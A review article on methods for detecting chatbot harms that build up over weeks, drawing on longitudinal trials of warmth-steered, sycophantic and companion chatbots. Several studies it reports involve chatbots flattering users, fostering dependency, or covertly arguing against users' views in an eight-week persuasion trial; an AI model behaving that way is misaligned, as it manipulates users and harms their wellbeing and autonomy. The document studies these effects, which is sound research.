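# Measuring harms of AI chatbots that appear only over weeks of use

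## Slow harms and the methods that could detect them

Safety researchers mostly test AI chatbots one reply or one conversation at a time, checking, for instance, whether a model gives out dangerous instructions. Such tests would miss some suspected harms because these would build up over weeks or months of ordinary use. A person might come to depend on a chatbot emotionally, see friends less, or gradually change their beliefs. To measure such harms, researchers have to follow the same people over time, usually by repeatedly asking them short questions in daily life and comparing the answers with records of their chatbot use.

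*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests need to take account of elapsed time. It compares two users who each mention low mood to a chatbot ten times, in about the same amount of text. One does so in a single conversation, and may simply be curious about the subject or thinking aloud. The other does so once a week for ten weeks, which is more worrying. A test that scores conversations separately may well flag the first user, but it can't distinguish the second from ten unrelated people who each had a bad day. Finding the weekly pattern requires linking the second user's conversations. Even then, the pattern would not prove that the chatbot did any harm, since the person may have been low for years or may keep coming back because talking helps.

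### What tests of one conversation measure

A single-session evaluation measures a model, or its effect on a person, within one conversation. Mitchell and colleagues define a session as an uninterrupted period in which a user talks with a chatbot. A static benchmark is narrower, because researchers run a model on a fixed set of inputs and score it by a fixed method, without following any users.

Benchmarks and single-session studies both have strengths. A benchmark can take seconds to run, and researchers can rerun it unchanged on the next model, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between the models. If a model produces a dangerous answer, anyone can copy and inspect it. Single sessions with human participants also measure effects on the person, such as whether they finished a task faster or changed their mind, and an hour-long laboratory study is easy to randomise.

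*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for the social behaviour of chatbots, scores a model's replies to the opening messages of chatty exchanges and its replies in conversations of at most five turns. In those longer conversations, the earlier assistant turns are ChatGPT's original replies. The benchmark therefore measures how a model responds at a given point in a conversation, but not how the model's own earlier replies would have changed that conversation. Its developers state that it cannot capture long-term patterns of interaction, and they call for studies of real users over time.

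Novelty is often the problem in studies with human participants. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists what changes after a first session: early excitement fades, and people learn what the tool can do, find unplanned uses for it, or stop using it. The list comes from a workshop proposal with no new data, but it suggests that a one-hour study can record enthusiasm that will not last or miss habits that have not yet formed.

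Until recently, few studies examined these systems in real use. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 papers on systems built around language models, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Only two of the papers studied how people behaved with a system released into everyday use, one for three days and the other for more than six months. Most of the reviewed systems were nothing like a companion chatbot, so the count reflects the field's usual research methods better than it reflects the evidence on emotional harm.

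None of this makes single-session tests wrong, but *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) warns against the mistake of concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained no unacceptable replies.

### The suspected harms and how fast they might develop

Mitchell and colleagues sort the long-run effects of chatbots into four groups: socio-affective risks (feelings and relationships), cognitive risks (thinking skills), epistemic risks (beliefs and goals), and clinical risks (mental illness and compulsive use). They explain why each effect would be slow but give no durations, so most of the time courses below are guesses based on each effect's mechanism.

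Emotional dependence belongs to the socio-affective group. A chatbot that remembers past conversations gives more personal replies, the bond strengthens, and the user turns to it more often. This would plausibly take weeks or months, about as long as other habits. How far it goes is in dispute. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide spectrum of involvement, so a study would do better to track how much each person's reliance rises or falls than to sort users into "dependent" and "not dependent".

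The second socio-affective harm is displacement of human contact, meaning that time with the chatbot, or help from it, replaces time with other people. Some experimental evidence on timing comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a deactivation experiment, in which existing users give up AI for a set period. It randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. On daily questionnaires, the fourteen-day group reported more social interactions than the one-day group, and the gap widened over the two weeks. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation relative to the one-day group, which is a small effect. Most participants used ChatGPT chiefly for practical tasks, so if AI was displacing human contact, it was probably by answering questions they would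 otherwise have asked a colleague or friend. The experiment shows contact recovering after people stop using AI, but it doesn't show how quickly contact declined after they started, and that decline could well have taken longer.

People who rely on a chatbot for a task could lose the skill through lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues compare this cognitive risk to the use of satellite navigation, which earlier studies linked to poorer spatial knowledge. A single session would not reveal the loss, because the user can still do the task with the chatbot's help. The loss seems more likely to develop over months than days. Questionnaires are also poorly suited to detecting it, since people may not notice a skill fading until they need it. Researchers would have to test users at intervals without the chatbot.

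Belief drift belongs to the epistemic group. Many small shifts may add up, or persuasive pressure may be spread so thinly across sessions that a detector examining only one session finds nothing. If an opinion moved by 0.2 points a week on a 100-point scale, no weekly survey could distinguish the change from ordinary noise, yet after a year the opinion would have moved about ten points. Opinions also change for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so without a comparison group, even well-measured drift is weak evidence of a chatbot's effect.

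Reinforcement of delusions, which Mitchell and colleagues also class as epistemic, could happen much faster. In their account, a chatbot keeps affirming a distorted belief, the user returns with a more elaborate version, and the accumulated conversation makes the next affirmation more likely. They note that the same content gets a safe response in a brief exchange. Part of this harm is therefore in the model's replies, and a long enough test conversation might detect it without human participants. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), for example, used simulated users and found that mental-health risk typically built up over several turns. Skill loss can't be tested this way, because the change is entirely in the person.

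A change over time does not by itself establish any of these harms. Li and colleagues stress that advice is often meant to change what people think or do, and that studies of AI companions have found momentary relief from loneliness. Researchers have to specify in advance which outcome counts as adverse. They also have to account for possible reverse causation. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both.

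### Accumulating, delayed and rare harms

Slow harms take at least two forms. One is harm that accumulates, growing a little with continued use, so closely spaced measurements should show a gradual increase. Li and colleagues add that the order and repetition of small failures matter, as well as their number. For instance, a request for personal information may be more likely to succeed once the user trusts the system. One result from Zhao and colleagues fits the idea of accumulation. Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while their usual daily minutes of use made no detectable difference. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign account length and early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways.

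Some harms appear only after a delay. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports research in which some users grieved when their AI companion received a personality update. A daily mood questionnaire might have shown these users to be content until the day of the update. Zhao and colleagues found a delayed benefit. The groups did not differ significantly in how competent or autonomous people felt at the end of the two weeks without AI, but they did two weeks later. This result calls for some caution because only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey. For delayed effects, the length of follow-up matters more than the number of questions, since even careful daily measurement for fourteen days can miss an effect that appears in week four.

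Repeatedly questioning the same people is close to useless for detecting harms that are immediate but rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives a seriously dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000. A study that follows 600 people for two weeks, at one conversation a day each, covers 8,400 conversations and has about a 92 percent chance of containing no such answer. To find these failures, researchers need either very large numbers of conversations or tests that deliberately provoke the model. It makes little difference whether the conversations come from the same people.

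Real cases will mix these patterns. A user who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot can also receive a single plainly dangerous reply, and a reply that looks harmless on its own can be harmful because of the months of use before it.

### Experience sampling and related methods

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that language technology researchers should treat a chatbot as an intervention and measure its effects on people with the tools of the behavioural sciences. They call for measures of how users change, data sets that span long periods, and training methods that use these measures and data to steer models away from long-run harm. They acknowledge that a user may be in a psychological state without ever mentioning it. Chat transcripts alone can therefore miss harms, and the obvious remedy is to ask users directly.

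People are bad at reconstructing how they spent their time and how they felt, so asking them once, after the fact, works poorly. Psychologists began long ago to collect reports during daily life instead. *SEMA3* (O'Brien, Dozo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which nine adults noted their feelings roughly once an hour for 30 days. Such studies stayed rare while they depended on participants remembering to fill in a paper form.

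*Validity and reliability of the Experience Sampling Method* (2010), a chapter first printed in 1992, traces the method to the University of Chicago in 1975, where Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi worked on it with students including Suzanne Prescott and Reed Larson. Participants carried a pager that went off at unpredictable moments, and each time they wrote down where they were, what they were doing, who they were with and how they felt. One high-school senior completed 38 reports in a week during which her plan to spend a year in Spain fell through. Between 12:15 and 1:30 on Wednesday, she went from very happy to very sad and very angry. For the rest of the week, she reported good moods in company and low ones when alone or in class. A questionnaire a month later would probably have recorded her disappointment but not this pattern.

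Stone and Shiffman (1994) introduced health research's own name for experience sampling, "ecological momentary assessment", in *Ecological momentary assessment (EMA) in behavorial medicine*. The review *Ecological momentary assessment* (2008) defines it as repeated sampling of people's current behaviour and experience, in real time and in their natural surroundings. The two names now cover much the same practice, and "experience sampling" here means both. A signal is an invitation to answer questions. Signals now usually arrive on a smartphone, often several times a day for one to four weeks, on a schedule the researcher chooses. This produces intensive longitudinal data, which are many closely spaced measurements of each person, usually twenty or more.

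Several related methods observe people at other rates. In a diary study, participants report once a day, typically about the whole day. This is less work for them, and the study can run for longer. In an early example that O'Brien and colleagues cite, 167 women reported their moods and menstrual symptoms every day for four to six months.

A panel survey gives the same people the same questionnaire a few times, weeks, months or years apart. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Among other things, it asked them to estimate their average daily chatting time over the past week. Two surveys can measure how much each person changed between them, but not whether the change was gradual or sudden. The estimates of chatting time also depend on users' memory.

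In a repeated-exposure trial, researchers randomly assign people to talk to a particular AI many times over days or weeks. Participants may talk to the AI daily, but researchers often survey them less frequently. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had one group talk to the companion chatbot Replika and another play word games over 21 days, with surveys along the way and a longer one on the last day.

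Usage logs automatically record when, how long and about what a person talked to a chatbot. They can capture every session, which no questionnaire does, but they contain nothing about the rest of the person's life. They are also useful for checking what people report about themselves. Two weeks after their experiment ended, Zhao and colleagues found that participants in the group that had gone fourteen days without AI reported clearly less AI use than the others. The ChatGPT records that 326 participants agreed to share also showed lower use in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant. This sample may have been too small to detect a real drop, or people who had just gone two weeks without AI may have overestimated how much they had changed.

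## What repeated exposure shows that one conversation does not

Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who already used it, whereas in repeated-exposure trials researchers give people an AI to use. In several trials from 2025 and 2026, researchers measured the same outcomes after the first conversation and again weeks later, so we can see how wrong they would have been had they stopped after one conversation. The size of the error depends a good deal on the outcome, and in one trial a single conversation had a far larger effect than eight weeks of use.

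### A chatbot steered towards friendship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison. Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and varied how "relationship-seeking" the AI was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, simulates emotions, claims to have had experiences, gradually discloses more about itself and acts invested in the user. A relationship-avoiding model is cold and formal.

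The researchers created these differences by changing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a language model, rather than by giving it written instructions. They used about 16,000 contrasting pairs of warm and cold replies to train a steering vector, which is another such list, and added it to the activations partway through the model (Llama-3.1-70B). They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive values make warm replies more likely, negative values make cold replies more likely, and 0 leaves the model's normal behavior unchanged. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the five resulting models.

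One reason to steer the model rather than rely on written instructions is that users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point. This stability matters more in a month-long trial than in a single session, because someone who has twenty conversations with a chatbot gets many chances to reshape it. However, steering the model towards warmth also made it much more sycophantic (inclined to agree with users and flatter them), so some of the effects below may be due to sycophancy.

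The study also randomly assigned participants to either discuss personal and emotional topics or debate UK policy, and to use either a model with notes on their earlier conversations or one without. Participants rated the AI after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday. At the start and end of the month, they filled in questionnaires on their mental and social health.

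Another 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session, then answered a follow-up survey about a month later without talking to the study's AI in between. The researchers randomised people to a version of the AI within each study, but not between the two studies. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may well differ from people who sign up for a single conversation, so differences between the studies are weaker evidence than differences within either of them.

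### First impressions that faded

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, and the rest came from the relationship-avoiding models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session. Boredom with the study can't explain this, since it should have lowered both ratings.

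Psychologists call this kind of fading habituation. For conversations about personal and emotional matters, it was strong enough to make the first session's results misleading. These conversations started out 2.6 points more engaging than political ones but lost 0.22 points a session relative to them. At that rate, the advantage disappears after about twelve sessions and then reverses. Over the whole month, participants found both kinds about equally engaging and rated the personal ones 4.3 points less helpful.

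Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically tune their models on preferences people express in single interactions, when warmth is most appealing. That seems right, but the warm models were still ahead after twenty sessions. A developer who asked people after a month would have ranked the models in the same order, with a smaller margin.

More warmth did not always have a stronger effect. Engagement, attachment and the wish for more AI companionship were highest with the model at 0.5, while the model at 1 put some people off. When the researchers placed 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the median for those released in 2025 was about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the level of warmth people found most attractive.

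Some judgements hardly changed over the month. Participants found warm and cold models equally helpful throughout. They saw the warm models as more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 14 points, but this difference was already present in the first weekly survey and did not grow, so a one-week study would have found it too.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research. "Liking" is the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and "wanting" is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two normally go together, but they can diverge, as when a gambler keeps returning to a game they enjoy less and less. A single measurement can record how much someone likes and wants a thing at that moment, but it can't show the two diverging over time.

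The study measured liking with ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was. Its main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were over for the week. This measure is rather indirect, since a person can be sad that something has ended without feeling an urge to go back to it.

Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm models than with the cold ones. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all conditions, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, however, and the approaching end of the study may have caused some of it. Participants also felt less understood by the AI and less connected to it as the weeks passed, and this decline was faster with warmer models too. Kirk and colleagues consider this the worrying part, because in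 a good friendship the sense of mutual understanding usually deepens even as the excitement wears off.

Two other measures support the same conclusion. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm model rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than people who had used a cold one, after adjustment for their answers at the start. Discussing personal topics rather than political ones raised the rating by 7.5 points. The researchers also told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and finishing at once. Forty-four percent chose to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay.

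The odds of saying goodbye were about half as high in the single-session study as in the month-long study, which implies a single-session rate of roughly 28 percent. How strongly the model sought a relationship affected goodbyes only in the month-long study. Even there, the warm and cold models did not differ significantly on average, because people were also fairly likely to say goodbye to the coldest model.

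A month after one conversation with a warm model, there was no detectable effect on people's desire for future AI companionship. The difference from the month-long study could be due to timing rather than repeated exposure, and the comparison was also not randomised. People in the month-long study stated their intentions on the day of their last conversation, while people in the single-session study stated theirs a month after their only one. If a single conversation had a strong effect that wore off within days, the results would look the same. A trial could separate repetition from recency by including a group whose only conversation takes place on the final day. The same uncertainty affects the finding that a month with a warm model raised belief in AI consciousness by 5 points while a single session had no detectable effect. The goodbye comparison avoids this problem because both groups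 made that choice soon after talking to the AI.

### The dependency profile and the number needed to harm

Average liking can fall while average wanting rises even if the two changes happen in different people. To check whether they happened in the same people, Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in liking and separation distress. Both rose for 45 percent of participants and both fell for 18 percent. Another 14 percent came to like the AI more while their distress fell. Over time, the remaining 23 percent liked the AI less but felt sadder when the conversations ended, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming.

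They report how much the AI's behaviour affected this profile as a number needed to harm. Epidemiologists use this figure for the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected. To calculate it, one divides 1 by the difference in risk between the exposed group and the comparison group:

$$\text{number needed to harm} = \frac{1}{\text{risk}_{\text{exposed}} - \text{risk}_{\text{comparison}}}$$

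One more person was harmed for every 23 who used a warm model rather than a cold one. That is a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points, for example 25 percent against 21 percent. The difference was the same between personal and political topics. It rose to about nine points, or one more person harmed for every 11, between people who discussed personal topics with a warm model and people who discussed politics with a cold one. Discussing personal topics with a warm model is the closest of these uses to how people use a companion app.

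These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because "harm" here means only that a user was sorted into a particular category, which is far from a clinical diagnosis. The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so a barely perceptible decline in liking counts as much as a steep one. Warm models also start with higher ratings and so have further to fall, which by itself could put more of their users into the group whose liking declined. The result is still useful because the comparison is randomised and a study of average effects would miss these people. But it is an early sign of a risk, and it needs repeating with better measures of wanting than one question about sadness.

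### No gain in health over the month

There is little to worry about if people keep wanting something that does them good. To check whether the chatbots did, Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. After a month, emotional health was practically the same whether people had used warm or cold models. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people), with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which excludes anything but a tiny effect. Social health did not differ significantly either.

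Participants felt better right after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank as the sessions went on and did not appear on the monthly questionnaires. A study that measured mood only before and after one conversation would have recorded the initial benefit but missed both later results.

However, comparing warm and cold models cannot reveal effects that both have in common. If talking to any AI every day made people a little lonelier, the two groups would still look alike. The nearest thing to a group without AI is the participants in the single-session study. People who discussed politics for a month had slightly better emotional health afterwards than those participants, while people who discussed personal matters had about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations were more a missed opportunity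 than a direct harm. Within the month-long trial, where topics were randomised, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower with personal topics than with political ones. This very small difference did not appear in the single-session study.

### Three weeks of flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at how a chatbot affects relationships with other people. The fourth of its five studies randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. The three AI groups had twelve conversations over three weeks.

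All three versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The sycophantic version had instructions to agree with users and support their reasoning. The neutral version's replies went through a second pass that removed any validating language, because models tend to agree with users even without instructions to do so. The challenging version questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. None of the versions had any memory of earlier conversations.

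Participants chose from 16 personal topics, which the researchers had built around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do real damage. This makes an effect of sycophancy easier to detect. The effect would probably be smaller in everyday use, where people also ask for help with things like recipes and emails.

The main finding is that the sycophantic group was less satisfied with real-world social interactions than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The two groups spent the same amount of time with other people, so measuring only social contact, whether by questionnaire or by phone records, would not have revealed this difference.

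Ibrahim and colleagues propose that people enjoyed the same amount of company less because the sycophantic AI raised the standard they compared it with. People felt more understood by other humans than by their AI by 0.56 points in the neutral group, but by only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible but less certain than the difference in satisfaction, because the researchers randomised which AI people used, not how understood they felt.

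The researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main test. The result compares sycophantic AI with neutral AI. The group without AI answered only an initial and a final survey, so it has no matching weekly record, and it remains unclear how much lower satisfaction was than it would have been without a chatbot. A lower average over three weeks also does not establish that satisfaction fell from one week to the next.

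The study's other effects differ in timing. Each week, participants reported how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. They still preferred people, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The shift had appeared by the first weekly survey, and the remaining two weeks showed only that it lasted. Participants had had about four conversations by that survey, so the study can't show whether the shift took one conversation or four.

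Participants felt increasingly understood by the AI over repeated conversations, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier ones. This feeling rose in both the sycophantic and neutral groups, but more steeply in the sycophantic group. No other response to the conversations increased, and mood and certainty stayed flat or declined slightly.

This result seems to conflict with that of Kirk and colleagues, whose participants felt less understood as the weeks went by. Both could be right, because the trials used different models, questions and topics, and Kirk and colleagues had half their participants debate public policy. But we can't assume that users in general either tire of a warm chatbot or grow closer to it.

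In another of the studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI in a single conversation, then asked them to imagine raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

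One session with a chatbot can thus begin to change how people anticipate conversations with other people. A single-session study cannot show whether they then enjoy those conversations less, because the conversations have not happened yet. Even if the chatbot affects people quickly, it takes a week to measure their satisfaction with a week of social life.

### Relief from loneliness that did not add up

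Studies of loneliness give the clearest example of a short-term effect that is easy to mistake for a lasting one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) first compared people's loneliness before and after one session. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos online.

De Freitas and colleagues then had people talk to an AI companion every day for a week. The conversations lasted 15 minutes and participants reported their loneliness each day, according to *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend*, a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, which is part of the business school where one of the researchers works. De Freitas and colleagues found the largest drop in loneliness on the first day and stable decreases after that. The relief lasted through the end of the week, even though earlier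 research with a less capable chatbot had found that people enjoyed it less over time.

A week of such decreases may not add up to a lasting one. If someone's loneliness rating falls from 50 to 40 during each day's conversation but is back at 50 the next morning, the chatbot has provided relief seven times in a week and the person is as lonely as before. The researchers' description became more precise between versions. In the working paper's abstract, the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", whereas the version published in 2026 refers to momentary reductions after use.

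Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested for lasting change. For two weeks, 296 students in their first semester at university either texted a chatbot called Sam, texted another first-year student picked at random, or wrote a brief journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to be consistently supportive, using principles from research on relationships. The journal entry was a single sentence about the day, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), a blog post about the study. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and those who texted Sam did no better than those who wrote journal entries.

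The two results are compatible. Sam may have cheered students up every evening without changing how lonely they were in general. Two weeks of texting with a stranger could lead to a new acquaintance on campus, which a chatbot can't offer. The result may not carry over to a housebound older person, because people in their first months at university have unusually good opportunities to make friends.

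The null result also doesn't rule out a small effect of the chatbot. If the researchers divided the students evenly, each group had about a hundred people. A study of that size can easily miss an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly what Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI.

A much larger trial points to a worse outcome. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a working paper from the research network CESifo, in which half of 12,365 French adults had personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days while the others went about their normal lives. The chatbot users rated their conversations as enjoyable, but compared with the other group they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family in person. With so many participants, even a very small difference can be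 statistically significant, so these results are better evidence that a problem exists than that it is large.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, who found no change in time spent with others. They compared one style of AI with another, while the French trial compared AI with no assigned AI. If talking to a chatbot takes time away from other people, it may take about the same amount whether or not the chatbot flatters the user.

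Even so, the French participants grew lonelier while enjoying their chats, and someone looking only at satisfaction ratings from the end of each chat would have thought things were going well.

### Persuasion that did not accumulate

Repeated exposure does not always reveal more harm than one conversation does. The best example is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view of a certain economic policy whenever that policy came up naturally in conversation. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The remaining participants did too, but then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

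Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because those experiments assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot could not force on them in ordinary life.

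This is strong evidence against one common fear, but it does not show that persuasion never accumulates. The two treatments differed in more than duration. In the open conversation, the AI argued about the policy directly. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, and people don't often mention economic policy when they ask for help with tasks such as writing a letter. A fair test of accumulation would keep the content of the conversations the same and vary only their number. The trial instead tested a realistic version of the threat, which is arguably more useful to know about.

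The effect of the open conversation may have faded soon afterwards, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives some idea of how much. In that study, people talked about a political issue with a version of GPT-4o that was trying to persuade them, and 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month later. If the same proportion held here, 21 points would shrink to about eight or nine, which is still far more than 1.

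A more serious reservation is that eight weeks may be too short to detect very slow drift. If the shift of 0.034 standard deviations were real and continued at the same pace for a year, it would reach about 0.22. That would matter across a large population but would still be smaller than the immediate effect of the single open conversation. There is no evidence that the pace would hold, and the measured shift is close to the smallest that a trial of this size can detect. The trial also does not show what happens when a chatbot reinforces views that a user already has. Sycophantic models are more likely to reinforce such views than to argue against them.

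### Which patterns need repeated measurement

A short study is enough for some questions. If a chatbot changes how people see it within the first few conversations and the change then lasts, as with the friend-or-tool ratings, a short study with one follow-up will detect nearly all of it. Researchers can also test whether the effect of a single session persists by adding one follow-up, as the persuasion research shows.

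By definition, habituation can't appear in a single session. Detecting it requires at least an early and a late rating from the same people, and a comparison group to check whether ratings fell only because people tired of the study. More ratings in between help show whether the decline has levelled off. Kirk and colleagues collected twenty ratings per person but summarised the change mainly as a straight line, which describes one month reasonably well but is a poor way to predict the next.

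Studying growth takes more than two measurements, because it matters when the growth happens. Weekly measurements in Kirk and colleagues' trial showed that separation distress climbed mostly in the last week, so the rise may have been a reaction to the study ending. The trial has more convincing evidence of growth in the differences between people who discussed personal matters with the AI and people who discussed politics. The personal group relied on the AI more, by 7 points at the start and 10 points in the fourth week. They also felt more comfortable disclosing things about themselves, and that gap grew from about 4 points to 9. Both groups faced the same ending, so a general reaction to it is a less likely explanation for these widening gaps.

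Kirk et al. and Ibrahim et al. took their final measurements when the conversations ended, so their trials could not have detected a delayed effect like the one Zhao et al. found for competence and autonomy. A single survey some weeks after the last conversation would be easy to add to any of these designs.

Researchers also need long observation to show that effects do not accumulate. Someone who has only the result of one conversation can multiply it by a year of use and predict alarming harm or, in the case of loneliness, a large benefit. Only a study that follows people for weeks can show that this multiplication is wrong, and even then the finding covers only the amount and duration of use that the researchers tested.

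Participants in these trials answered most of the repeated questions right after a conversation or at the end of a week. A person who feels less lonely at the end of a chat may still feel that way hours later, or may be as lonely as before within the hour. To find out, researchers would have to ask at other times of the day.

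## How to sample people's experience of chatbot use

To learn how people feel in the hours after a chat, or on days without one, researchers have to decide when to ask, how often and in what words. They also have to match the answers to a record of when each person used the chatbot. Hardly anyone has done all of this with chatbot users, so the most useful examples come from research on loneliness, stress and smartphones.

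### Choosing the moments

The classic experience-sampling schedule prompts participants to answer questions at random times. In *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness*, researchers divided the hours from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. into eight equal blocks and sent one prompt at a random moment in each, every day for a week. Participants couldn't predict the prompts, so their answers were a fair sample of their waking life. With chatbot users, some answers would come shortly after a chat and others from time with friends or alone at work. Researchers could then compare each person's answers after recent chatbot use with the same person's other answers.

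Random signals work badly for infrequent conversations. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* surveyed 270 people who used ChatGPT for emotional support. Thirty-eight percent did so a couple of times a month, and another 36 percent less than once a month. Someone who has two such conversations a month will have, on average, about half a conversation during the schedule of eight signals a day for a week. The chance of a signal in the hour after any given conversation is a little over half, so about three in four of these participants would finish the week without receiving a signal in the hour after such a conversation.

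Diary studies survey participants only once a day, often at a fixed time. In *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, Li, Yang and Bao (2026) had 260 Chinese design students report their AI use and their confidence in their design work on 14 teaching days. Daily answers are good for totals, such as how many people someone spoke to, and Zhao and colleagues used them this way in their deactivation experiment. But if a student uses AI more and feels more confident on the same day, one evening report can't show which came first. A fixed time also samples the same point in a person's routine every day. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot at 11 p.m. every night and answers a survey at 9 p.m. always answers about 22 hours after the last chat, when any effect on mood has probably gone.

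Researchers can instead survey people after each relevant conversation. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, asked frequent users of AI for emotional support to fill in a form after each such conversation for two weeks. The 24 people who completed the study wrote 92 entries, and the researchers also analysed 75 chat transcripts, so they could read what people felt alongside what the chatbot had written. This method captures nearly every relevant conversation if participants cooperate, but researchers need usage logs to check whether they did. The study required at least three entries per person, and people averaged just under four.

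In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten students and workers gave up language models for four days and made a diary entry when they felt the urge to use one, with a minimum of five entries a day. They wrote 200 entries, exactly five per person per day on average, so the total probably reflects the minimum more than the number of urges. Still, the diaries recorded moments when someone wanted to use AI and didn't, which no usage log contains.

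Surveys triggered only by chatbot use don't record how people feel at other times, so they provide no basis for comparison. A person who reports feeling calm after each of ten chats may have been just as calm at other times. People may also turn to a chatbot when they feel worse than usual, and very bad moods tend to improve with time anyway, so an improvement after a chat may not be due to the chatbot.

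*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) followed 60 adults who talked about their stress with one of two chatbots every other day for four weeks. Both chatbots remembered earlier conversations, and one also had data on sleep, heart rate and activity from a ring the participant wore. In each session, participants recalled a recent stressful situation, wrote about it, rated their feelings, chatted, and rated their feelings again. They felt better after chatting. At the start of the study, for example, pleasantness ratings rose by about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale among those using the chatbot without ring data.

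However, participants gave their first rating just after bringing something stressful to mind. They might have recovered as much without chatting, and the ratings can't rule this out because nobody rated their feelings at times without a chat. The schedule was better suited to the study's purpose of comparing the two chatbots, since both groups went through the same steps. The study found no significant difference between the chatbots in how much feelings improved.

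Unlike the ratings, the ring also recorded data outside the chats. Average heart rate was about 81 beats a minute in the hour before a conversation, 76 during it and 80 in the hour after. If the conversations calmed people physically, the effect was brief. But Shimgekar and colleagues don't attribute the dip to the chatbot, because they did not adjust for physical activity and the three averages came from different sets of sessions.

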